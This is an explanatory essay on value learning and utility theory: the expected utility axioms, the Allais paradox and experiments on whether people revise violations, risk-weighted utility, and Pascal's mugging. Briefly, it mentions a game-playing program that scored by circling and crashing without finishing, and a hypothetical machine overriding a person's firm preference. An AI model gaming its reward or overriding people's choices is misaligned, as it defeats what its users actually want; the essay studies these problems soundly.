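# Whether the utility functions that formal agents infer match what people value

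## What a utility function is, and three things called a person's utility

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent with that function prefers the option whose outcomes have the higher average number, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use utility functions to model how people choose, and computer scientists use them to specify what a program should aim for. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) combines the two uses. If human preferences have the form of a utility function, a machine could infer that function from what people do and act on it, so nobody would have to write down human values. Researchers call this plan value learning. It works only if people have such a function, or would have one after enough thought, and if their behaviour gives enough evidence to infer it.

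Much current practice takes this for granted. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that the main techniques for fitting AI systems to human values, including training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, all model human preferences as a function to maximise. They think this is a mistake. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticises the approach but describes it as the field's dominant technical paradigm.

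### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

If a person can compare any two options on a finite list, and the comparisons never run in a circle, then anyone can number the options so that better ones get higher numbers. These numbers show only the order of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why averaging them is unreliable. An even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average for an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5. Renumbering the top option from 5 to 10 keeps the order the same, but the second gamble now averages 5 and beats the first. An agent that has to choose between gambles therefore needs numbers whose distances from each other are meaningful, as well as their order.

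In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such numbers exist. They considered preferences among lotteries, in which each outcome has a known probability, and set four conditions, called the expected utility axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the axioms with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

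- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Being equally happy with an apple and a banana satisfies this. Having no view on how they compare does not.
- Transitivity: someone who likes the apple at least as much as the banana, and the banana at least as much as the chocolate, likes the apple at least as much as the chocolate.
- Independence: take two coins of the same weight. Both pay chocolate on tails; on heads one pays an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas prefers the apple coin, whatever the weight, because the chocolate is common to both.
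- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the other two, there is some weighting of a coin between apple and chocolate at which the person would as soon flip the coin as take the banana.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet all four conditions, some utility function represents them, meaning that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If the preferences violate any of the conditions, no such function exists. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem is about the pattern in a person's preferences, so it holds whatever mental process produces them, even if the person never calculates anything.

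The best-known defence of the transitivity axiom is the money pump. A person who would swap A for B, and B for C, and would then pay a little to swap C for A, ends up with A again and less money, and a trader can repeat the cycle indefinitely. Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, which a sensible person might be unable to rank. Completeness matters for machines too, because, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues, a designer can encode a goal as rewards only if the goal leaves no values incomparable. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would never risk their lives for $10, though the same people will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. Many people violate independence when they choose between the lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais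 devised.

### Reading a number off a choice

Suppose the axioms hold for someone who likes outcome A best, C least, and B somewhere in between. We can find out where by offering the person a choice between B for certain and a ticket that gives A with some probability and C otherwise. The person takes the ticket when the chance of A is 95% but chooses B when it is 30%. The person is indifferent at some probability between those two, say 70%.

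The scale and the zero point are arbitrary, so we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The ticket's expected utility is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since B is exactly as good as the ticket, u(B) = 0.7.

That number can be used to predict the person's other choices. An even chance of B or C is worth 0.35, and a 40% chance of A, otherwise C, is worth 0.40, so the person should choose the second gamble. An experimenter can check whether they do. If the scale ran from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, B's utility would be 3.8 and the prediction would be the same.

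The method cannot compare utilities between people. Two people may both put B at 0.7 even though one would be delighted with A and the other sees it only as the best of several bad options. A machine that serves several people needs some further assumption before it can add their utilities.

### Decisions that unfold over time

The theorem treats an outcome as one finished thing, but robots and people act step by step. Computer scientists model this as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state and reward, where the reward is a single number the agent receives. "Markov" means that the present state includes everything about the past that affects what happens next.

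*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (training a program by reward), gives the example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat, because somebody then has to rescue it. The reward function is the full list of such numbers, one for each state or action. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "search on a high battery, recharge on a low one".

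The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the expected sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards are usually shrunk by a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a can on the next step counts in full, a can one step later counts 0.9, and a can one step after that counts 0.81. With a factor near zero, almost only the next step's reward counts. Regret measures how badly a policy does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines it as the best achievable expected return minus the policy's expected return. If the best policy would bring in 10 on average and the robot's policy brings in 6, its regret is 4.

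A reward function is thus a utility function broken into steps, and not every utility function can be broken up this way. Bowling and colleagues prove that this requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal indifference. Roughly, an earlier step may shrink the difference in utility between two continuations by the discount factor, but may not change it in any other way. Promises are a counterexample. A person may slightly prefer a quiet evening to visiting a friend, but strongly prefer the visit after promising to come. A designer can fix this by recording the promise as part of the state, but has to know beforehand which parts of the past people care about. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) arrives at a similar condition and concludes that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, may give inadequate results unless the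 person's preferences are known to satisfy it.

### Choice, experience and reflection

So far "utility" has meant whatever an observer can infer from choices. Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used the word to mean pleasure and the absence of pain, and nineteenth-century economists followed him. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls the modern notion decision utility and Bentham's notion experienced utility. In its example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

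People with normal memories do something similar. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people each held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they kept the hand in for 30 seconds more after the first 60, while the experimenter warmed the water by one degree without telling them. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer. Of the 21 people whose pain ratings had clearly dropped towards the end, 17 chose it. A second group of 37, who gave no ratings during the trials, split in much the same way. The proposed explanation is that people remember an episode by its worst moment and its end, and hardly at all by its length.

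A machine that inferred preferences from these choices alone would conclude that most of the participants wanted another half-minute of cold water. Yet they pulled their hands out as soon as they were allowed to. When the researchers described a long and a short trial to people and asked them to compare the two directly, nearly everyone chose the short one. These trials were hypothetical and the experiments unpublished, so they are only a rough guide to what the original participants would have said on reflection. Still, they suggest that a person's utility can also mean what the person would endorse on reflection (after reconsidering with more information, argument or time), which is distinct from both choice and experience.

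In the cold-water case, reflection and experience favour the same option, but they can differ. Kahneman and colleagues say that experienced utility is the right standard only where a separate value judgement makes it so, and many people would, after careful thought, still choose a painful project over a pleasant afternoon. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. The addict's choice conflicts with their reflection, and how the drug feels does not settle which to act on. Sotala also cites a task in which children receive the treats on whichever tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand the rule, so it would be unreasonable to infer that they prefer fewer treats.

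Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, while many economists identify it with the choices themselves. The economists' reading makes completeness easy to satisfy, since a person who has to choose always chooses something. But on that reading, we can't say that someone chose wrongly.

### Value learning and what it assumes

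A utility function written by hand can leave out something its designer cares about. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program trained on the score in a boat-racing game. It learned to score highly by going round in circles and crashing, and it never finished the course. Value learning researchers hope that data about people will fill such gaps.

*What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, describes inferring from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what people care about. The aim is for a powerful AI system to maximise that function and make the world better than people could have made it themselves. More modest versions of value learning aim to imitate people or to help with a narrow task. The ambitious version needs a utility function that is accurate far more widely than economics requires. An economic model of shoppers has to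 be accurate only about ordinary purchases, but a machine that maximises a function without limit will search for whatever outcomes score highest. The function therefore has to be accurate about everything the machine can bring about, including outcomes no one has ever faced.

To make the problem as easy as possible, Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data, and even the ability to place people in simulated worlds with false memories and watch what they do. Still, to do better than people, the machine has to know which of their actions were mistakes, so every proposal contains some assumption about human error, and that assumption may be false. A reader of the essay objected that someone with different memories might be a different person, with different values. Shah agreed that if so, the search for a person's true utility function has a serious problem.

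*What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an essay from the same online discussion, states two hypotheses that would make the ambitious version reasonable. The first, the human utility hypothesis, is that a utility function is often a useful model of human preferences. The word "useful" is needed because any behaviour maximises some function, even if only one that gives a point for each thing the person actually does. The second hypothesis is that, given enough time and resources for reflection, a person's values would converge on some utility function. This leaves open whether different people would converge on the same one.

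The essay's main argument for the human utility hypothesis is that most of economics rests on it. One commenter thought a better argument was that nobody can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so a consistent approximation may lose little. Another replied that a parent loves their children far more than chocolate but sometimes gets fed up with them, while the liking for chocolate never wavers. A method that trusted the most consistent preference would put the chocolate first. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects more generally that preferences mix values with other signals and contain no record of why anyone holds them. Sotala illustrates why those reasons matter with American property law, which once gave landowners everything above their land without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. This took away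 little that landowners cared about, but seeing that requires knowing why they wanted the airspace, which a ranking of outcomes does not include.

Arguments like the money pump support convergence on reflection. If incoherent preferences make people lose things they want, people who thought for long enough might remove the incoherence. Shah suspects, though, that the result could depend on the path their reflection takes, so that hearing a convincing moral argument A but not B would leave someone with different goals than hearing B but not A. Either hypothesis can fail without the other. People who choose erratically today might settle on one coherent set of values after reflection, while reflection might lead those who already choose consistently to want something else. But if people stand by their choices after seeing clearly that those choices break an axiom, that counts against both hypotheses.

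## Allais's lotteries and what people choose after reflection

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known test of this kind in 1953. In it, a person makes two choices between lotteries with prizes in millions of francs.

- First choice: lottery A pays 100 for certain. Lottery B pays 500 with probability 10%, 100 with probability 89% and nothing with probability 1%.
- Second choice: lottery C pays 100 with probability 11% and nothing otherwise. Lottery D pays 500 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise.

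Many people choose A and D. A is a certain fortune, and B risks it for a chance at a larger one. In the second choice the person will probably win nothing either way, so giving up a one in a hundred chance of winning for a prize five times as large looks like a good trade.

No utility function gives both A and D the higher expected utility. Preferring A to B means

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0).

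Taking 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring D to C means

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0).

Taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100),

which contradicts the earlier result. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, the first choice requires u(500) to be below 1.1 and the second requires it to be above 1.1. It doesn't help to suppose that extra money matters less to the rich, because that only changes the value of u(500).

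The American statistician Leonard Savage found a way to make the conflict visible. Imagine a hundred numbered tickets, one of which decides the prize.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

On tickets 12 to 100, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. If we cover the last column, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who picks A should also pick C, and anyone who picks B should also pick D.

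### Savage's correction and Allais's defence

Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, reconstructs the dispute from the proceedings of a conference on risk held in Paris in May 1952. Almost nobody at the conference thought that expected utility described how people choose. Even the economist Paul Samuelson, who defended the theory, called it "rather insignificant" for that purpose. The theory's defenders and critics disagreed about how a rational person would choose. Savage presented its axioms as principles that nobody would want to break deliberately.

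Outside the conference sessions, Allais put one or more choice problems to Savage, whose answers broke Savage's own axiom. In a book published two years later, Savage admitted to being drawn to A and D, but then laid out the tickets in a table. In the table, both choices depended on whether Savage would prefer the smaller prize for certain or ten chances in eleven of the larger one, given that the ticket was one of the first eleven. Savage preferred the certain prize, and so switched from D to C. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) opens with Savage's comment on the switch: "In reversing my preference … I have corrected an error." Switching from A to B would have restored consistency just as well.

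Allais thought there was nothing to correct, and Mongin finds two reasons for this in his writings. The first is that a very prudent person may value certainty for itself. Only A offers certainty, so such a person can play safe in the first choice and go for the larger prize in the second. The second reason is that the value of some chances in a lottery depends on what the other chances bring. Eleven chances of winning 100 million have a different value when the other 89 bring the same prize than when they bring nothing. This directly contradicts the sure-thing principle, under which people should consider the eleven chances on their own.

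Allais also proposed settling the matter experimentally, by observing the choices of people whom everyone regards as rational. Later in 1952 Allais sent out a questionnaire, and 46% of about a hundred respondents violated expected utility on these lotteries. The respondents were mainly decision theorists and students at an elite engineering school, and Mongin doubts that a reputation or an exam result is a good sign of rationality. An experimenter can improve on the proposal by recruiting ordinary people, showing them the conflict in their choices, and seeing whether they do as Savage did.

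### Letting people read both arguments

Experimenters first established that the pattern was common. In five studies published from 1968 to 1979, the share of people who violated expected utility on lotteries like Allais's ranged from 27% to 61%. The 61% figure comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who chose the numbers in their lotteries to bring out the effect. Most violators chose A with D, as in Allais's pattern, and few chose B with C.

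Several of these studies also asked people to reconsider their choices. Kenneth MacCrimmon gave 38 businessmen two written answers, one defending the axiom and one defending the Allais choices, and then interviewed them. They had moved towards the axiom by the end of the interviews. But a subject might take an interviewer's explanation as a hint, so in 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky dropped the interview. Their 29 subjects chose, read an argument against their choice, and chose again. In the second round, 17 of the 29 made the Allais choices.

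Slovic and Tversky then reversed the order and had 39 other people rate the two arguments before making any choices. These people tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but clearly favoured Savage's axiom when they chose. MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found a similar split in 1979. Ten of their 19 subjects always chose as expected utility requires on lotteries of Allais's type, yet on average these ten rated a rule about preferring certainty higher than the rules they were following. Obeying an axiom is therefore weak evidence of believing in it. Slovic and Tversky drew no conclusion from their two experiments, and Tversky soon stopped testing whether choices were rational.

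Mongin proposes counting only people whose final choices agree with the rules they endorse. Vincent Eli applied this test in a doctoral thesis (2017). Among the people who passed, more endorsed a rule favouring certainty than one favouring expected utility. Mongin wants the result checked with a wider set of rules.

Slovic and Tversky's sample was small, and their subjects were not playing for money. Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the experiment with 147 people and paid each person according to one of their choices. Before reading any argument, 60 people (41%) violated the sure-thing principle. These 60 then read Savage's argument, and the other 87 read Allais's. When everyone chose again, 61 people (still 41%) violated the principle.

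The total stayed steady even though many people switched. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it to obey the principle, while 33 of the 87 who read Allais's argument went from obeying it to violating it. Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers, but more people read Allais's. At first the two possible violations were about equally common. Afterwards 50 of the 61 violators made the Allais choices, and only 11 made the reverse ones, for which nobody has offered an argument. Reflection removed much of what looked like carelessness, and most of the remaining violations fit a pattern that people could give reasons for.

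### Showing people their own inconsistencies

An argument written by someone else can sway people toward whichever choice it supports. Some newer experiments instead confront people with their own earlier choices.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The same decision appeared in several forms, such as a gamble in two stages and the same gamble with the probabilities multiplied out. When a student answered the two differently, the researchers showed both answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. The student could then change one answer, both or neither. The researchers broke the independence axiom into six simpler principles to make it easier to judge.

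The main results concern the 237 of these students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later. They showed 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies at the start and 8.4% by the end of the second session. Circular preferences fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%. The researchers also offered revisions to students whose answers already agreed. Students changed inconsistent answers 46.0% of the time but consistent ones only 1.9% of the time, so they were not just changing answers because someone had asked. They may still have been trying to please the researchers, since a student who guessed that the researchers wanted consistency would also have left consistent answers alone.

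Reconsideration did not make people's choices more consistent with one of the six principles, which Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of background counterfactuals. They relate violations of it to people judging an outcome against what might have happened instead. Something similar happens in Allais's lotteries, where the prize on the other 89 tickets changes how people feel about the first eleven. The general improvement is therefore little evidence about the principle in dispute between Savage and Allais.

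Nielsen and Rehbeck measured separately whether people endorse an axiom and whether they follow it. Their 110 students first saw six axioms written as rules about coloured circles, with each circle standing for an unknown lottery. For each rule, students decided whether to have a choice made for them according to the rule or to choose for themselves, and their decision could affect how much real money they received. They then chose between lotteries designed to lead them to violate the axioms. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and a choice they had made, and could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

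To check whether students would accept any rule they were shown, the researchers included the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Students selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time. Students who selected a real axiom were no more likely to obey it. When they saw that their lottery choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected, they changed the choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards.

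The average covers very different axioms. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, someone who picks an option from a list of three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. Students corrected 78% of their violations of this axiom. They corrected only 34% of their violations of the independence axiom, and in nearly half the cases they changed nothing. Branch independence is the axiom closest to Allais's lotteries. Under it, if two options share an outcome, replacing that outcome in both with another should not reverse a preference between them. Students corrected 55% of their violations of branch independence and never dropped the rule, but there were only 22 violations, all on a single question.

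An online version with 500 people tested the independence axiom alone. When people's lottery choices broke a rule they had selected, they changed those choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases, whether the rule was the axiom or its opposite. For this axiom, then, willingness to revise shows only that some people will change their choices to match whatever rule they are presented with.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data. The original analysis had counted every decision separately, so a person who broke many rules counted many times, and an axiom tested by four questions counted four times as much as an axiom tested by one. After reducing these problems, they still found that people corrected violations of real axioms more often than violations of control axioms, but only two axioms produced the difference: transitivity and the independence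 of irrelevant alternatives. They found no reliable difference for the other four, though the data on some were thin. Branch independence, for example, had only eight violations of the control axiom for comparison. They then ran a new experiment on the independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. On average, those who had selected and broken the axiom corrected 21% of their violations, against 7% for those who had selected and broken its opposite, so the effect persisted but was far smaller than in the laboratory.

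Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the procedure and got nearly the opposite result. They left out the control axioms and let everyone revise everything. Their main sample was 237 people at the University of Bonn, and they tested four axioms: transitivity, branch independence, consistency (treating two lotteries with the same probabilities alike) and dominance. Dominance requires choosing the lottery that gives at least as high a chance of reaching every amount and a higher chance of reaching at least one.

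They classed a violation as a mistake if the person came to endorse the axiom and corrected the choice, and as intentional if the person came to reject the axiom and kept violating it. Testing 237 people on four axioms gave 948 cases. In 59% of them the person never violated the axiom, and in 16% the behaviour was too mixed to interpret. Of the remaining quarter, 70% were intentional violations and 30% were mistakes. For branch independence, 91% were intentional (58 people, against 6 who made mistakes).

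### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how attractive the axioms looked to participants. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 82% of students selected branch independence, compared with 40% in Herweg and colleagues' experiment in Bonn. Herweg and colleagues left out the control axioms, which state the opposite of each rule, because a sensible rule looks better next to an absurd one. They also renamed the rules "choice assistants" and described them more precisely, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of the control axioms.

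Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered revisions only to people who had selected an axiom and then broken it, so they did not count people who rejected an axiom from the start and broke it on purpose. Herweg and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction by applying it to their own data. The table gives the share of clearly classifiable violations that were intentional.

| Axiom | Everyone | Only people who first selected the axiom |
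|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

The restriction lowers each figure by about 30 percentage points, enough to change the overall conclusion. People still violate branch independence intentionally more often than by mistake, but so few cases remain that the difference could be due to chance.

The wider count will include some people who were tired or bored, because anyone who declined an axiom at the start, broke it and then clicked through the final stage without changing anything counts as an intentional violator. In about 70% of the intentional cases, the person's view of the axiom was the same at the end as at the beginning, which could reflect a settled opinion or a lack of interest. Nielsen and Rehbeck's data have a similar problem with the conflicts people left alone, which rose from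 31% at the first opportunity to revise to 40% at the last, although a difference of that size could be chance.

Herweg and colleagues expected the display to matter too. In one of their problems, the first lottery dominates the second by a small margin, but if the last of four possible events occurs, the first pays nothing and the second pays €30. A table that lines up the two lotteries event by event makes that comparison obvious, and someone who wants to avoid regret might choose the dominated lottery for a reason they would defend. Nielsen and Rehbeck had listed only prizes and probabilities. When Herweg and colleagues did the same for 112 more people, nobody violated dominance. For the other three axioms, however, between 71% and 87% of the clear violations were intentional, much as before. So visible regret explains why people violate dominance, but not why the two experiments had different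 results for the other axioms.

Pressure to please the experimenter affects every design that shows people a rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online result shows this most clearly, since people changed their choices to fit the independence axiom and its opposite equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave their online subjects a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have obvious but wrong answers. People who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices to fit the independence axiom as to drop it (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. On Savage's account, the more reflective people should have come to accept the axiom more often, but they did not.

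It is also unclear what it means when people don't revise their choices. Bayle and colleagues point out that the two axioms people reliably return to are simple, while independence, branch independence and dominance involve mixing probabilities. People may fail to correct a violation because they can't see it, even when it is in front of them. But Bayle and colleagues also conclude that violations of independence are better understood as a rejection of the axiom. Both explanations can't fully hold, because if people don't understand the conflict, their persistence is little evidence of what they value.

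In the ticket experiments, people see the conflict explained through the particular lotteries they have just chosen between. This makes the sure-thing principle about as plain as it can be, yet 41% of Humphrey and Kruse's subjects still violated it afterwards. I therefore put more weight on these continued violations than on a failure to apply an abstract rule about coloured circles.

Even so, nobody in these experiments reflected for longer than two laboratory sessions, but the hypothesis is that people would converge on a utility function if they had as much time as they needed.

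### Risk-weighted expected utility

If some people would still choose A and D after any amount of thought, they might be following a different rule that is just as coherent. The philosopher Lara Buchak sets out such a rule in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her rule uses utilities and probabilities, but also how much weight the person gives to the better possibilities in a gamble compared with the worse ones.

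To calculate risk-weighted expected utility (REU), list the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Start with the utility of the worst, which the person is sure to get at least. Then add each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement's value.

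Suppose a person has that r, with u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 2. Lottery A is worth 1 and lottery B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so the person chooses A. Lottery C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and lottery D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the person chooses D. With this r, a person makes the Allais choices whenever u(500) is between 1.21 and 2.99.

Psychologists use similar formulas to describe behaviour. *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* (2007) gives the most common explanation of the paradox, that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Buchak's person, by contrast, judges the probabilities correctly, and their r expresses how they want to trade security against the prospect of something better.

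The main reply concerns choices made in stages. Suppose the same person holds lottery A, and an official draws a ticket but first announces only whether its number is above 11. If it is, the person collects 100 million. Otherwise, the official offers to swap A for B before reading out the number. A is still worth 1, but B now gives ten chances in eleven of 500 million, which is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so the person swaps. But someone who always swaps at that point has in effect chosen B from the start, which they ranked below A. If they foresee this, they will pay a little to avoid the offer or the announcement. An expected utility maximiser never has reason to pay to avoid free information of this kind.

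Mongin traces such arguments back to Samuelson at the 1952 conference, where Allais dismissed them. The economist Mark Machina answered them more fully in 1989. The argument assumes that once the first announcement has ruled out tickets 12 to 100, the person should choose as if those tickets had never existed. This assumption is the sure-thing principle applied over time, and someone who rejects it can keep to the original plan because of the risks they have already run. This answer saves the Allais choices from contradiction, but the person must either keep to a plan they would no longer choose or, by their own ranking, be worse off for having an extra option.

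Other defenders of expected utility describe the outcomes in more detail. They say that winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed 100 million is worse than just winning nothing, so B's worst outcome is not the same as D's. If the two have different utilities, the contradiction disappears. But an observer who can treat outcomes as different whenever a choice looks inconsistent can fit a utility function to any set of choices, so this defence needs an independent reason to think that the person cares about the difference.

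### What a machine would miss by calling violations noise

Suppose a machine assumes that people maximise expected utility but make random errors, and that errors are rarer when they lose more expected utility. Its data come from someone who chooses A and D every time. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, the expected utility of A exceeds that of B by 0.11 − 0.10 u(500), and C exceeds D by the same amount. The machine must therefore assign the same probability to A and C. If that probability is 80%, then D has probability 20%, and the chance of A and D together is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. This product is at most 0.25, when every probability is a half. The machine's best explanation of these consistent choices is therefore that the person chooses at random, with equal probability, and more observations of the same two choices will only make it more confident in that explanation.

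The same calculation can also test the noise assumption. The chance of choosing B and C together is also 0.2 × 0.8, so random errors should produce the two kinds of violation equally often. Humphrey and Kruse's results roughly fit this before their subjects had read the arguments, but not afterwards, when there were 50 violations in one direction and 11 in the other.

A machine that acted on its estimate could do harm. Its best estimate of u(500) is 1.1, which makes A and B equally good. If other evidence raised this estimate to 1.2, the machine would exchange the person's certain 100 million for lottery B and treat their consistent preference for A as a mistake.

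The machine would also misread choices that break no axiom. In the earlier example with outcomes A, B and C, indifference between B and a 70% chance of A, otherwise C, gave u(B) = 0.7. For Buchak's cautious person, with r(p) = p², the true figure is 0.7² = 0.49. The machine's figure is too high because it doesn't account for the person's caution. This error can lead to the wrong choice between an even chance of A or B and an 80% chance of A, otherwise C. The machine calculates values of 0.85 and 0.80 and picks the first, while the person values them at about 0.62 and 0.64 and prefers the second. Mongin reports that experimenters have repeatedly found this kind of problem in real data, with the same person yielding different utility curves depending on which choices the experimenter uses to measure them.

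Treating departures from expected utility as noise is still often correct. Benjamin and colleagues fitted an expected utility model to their students' choices, counting every departure from it as error. The variance of the errors fell by 70% between the first choices and the last, and they found no systematic change in the students' risk aversion. A machine that treated every first answer as a true preference would have kept circular preferences that most of the students gave up once they had seen them.

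A machine could ask people which of their violations of an axiom they stand by, and treat only the others as errors. But it would face the same problem as the experimenters. The number of violations it recorded as errors could depend on whether it presented the axiom beside its absurd opposite, and whether it consulted people who had never accepted the axiom.

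## Pascal's mugging and utilities without a bound

The people who chose A and D in Allais's lotteries broke an axiom. A utility function can also conflict with human judgement when no axiom is obviously at fault. This is easiest to see in a function that someone has written down. Suppose an agent's utility function gives one point for each happy day of life, or for each life saved, with no upper limit. This function is unbounded, meaning that for any number, some outcome scores higher.

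The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a test case for agents of this kind in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

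The threat is very improbable, but the agent still has to assign it a probability. Under Solomonoff induction, a standard formal version of Occam's razor, each hypothesis is a computer program, and each extra bit of length halves its probability. The program's running time and memory use don't affect its probability. If an extra arrow takes ten more bits, the threat becomes about a thousand times less probable, while the number of victims rises from 7.6 trillion to the value of that tower. The number of victims therefore grows much faster than the probability shrinks.

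Paying might also cause the deaths, but that chance cancels the chance of preventing them only if the two are exactly equal, because any difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else. One reader of the essay argued that they would not cancel, since people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky still would not pay: "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars". A program that maximises expected utility would act on the result of the calculation.

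*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with an offer. The mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day, or 1 util. Pascal gives a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise, however generous. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The promise has an expected value of 100 utils and the wallet is worth only 1, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

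Pascal's mistake, if he made one, may have been to name a single probability for every promise before hearing how large the promise was. Earlier in the dialogue, he gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would repay ten times the wallet's value, but a much lower chance that the mugger would repay two thousand times its value. If the probability always fell fast enough as the promise grew, no promise would justify handing over the wallet.

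### De Blanc's theorem

An agent that considers every computable possibility cannot count on its probabilities falling fast enough to keep its expected utility finite. The St Petersburg gamble, for example, pays 2 utils with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total grows without limit.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that, under two conditions, some agents face a similar problem whenever they consider an action they have not yet tried. The proof treats actions and outcomes as numbers, and the world as an unknown function from actions to outcomes.

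- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen so far, and some computable rule sets a positive minimum for each of these probabilities.
- The utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value stays above some computable function that is also unbounded. Every computable unbounded utility function meets this condition.

Under these conditions, the sum that defines the expected utility of an untried action does not converge. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs, in a fixed numbering, gives for that action. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. From each program that gives a new largest output, de Blanc constructs a possible world that fits all the agent's evidence and in which the absolute value of the action's utility is at least that output. The construction is mechanical, so there is a computable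 function q(x) such that each of these worlds has a probability of at least 1/q(x). Since B(x) exceeds q(x) infinitely often, infinitely many terms in the sum have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum cannot converge.

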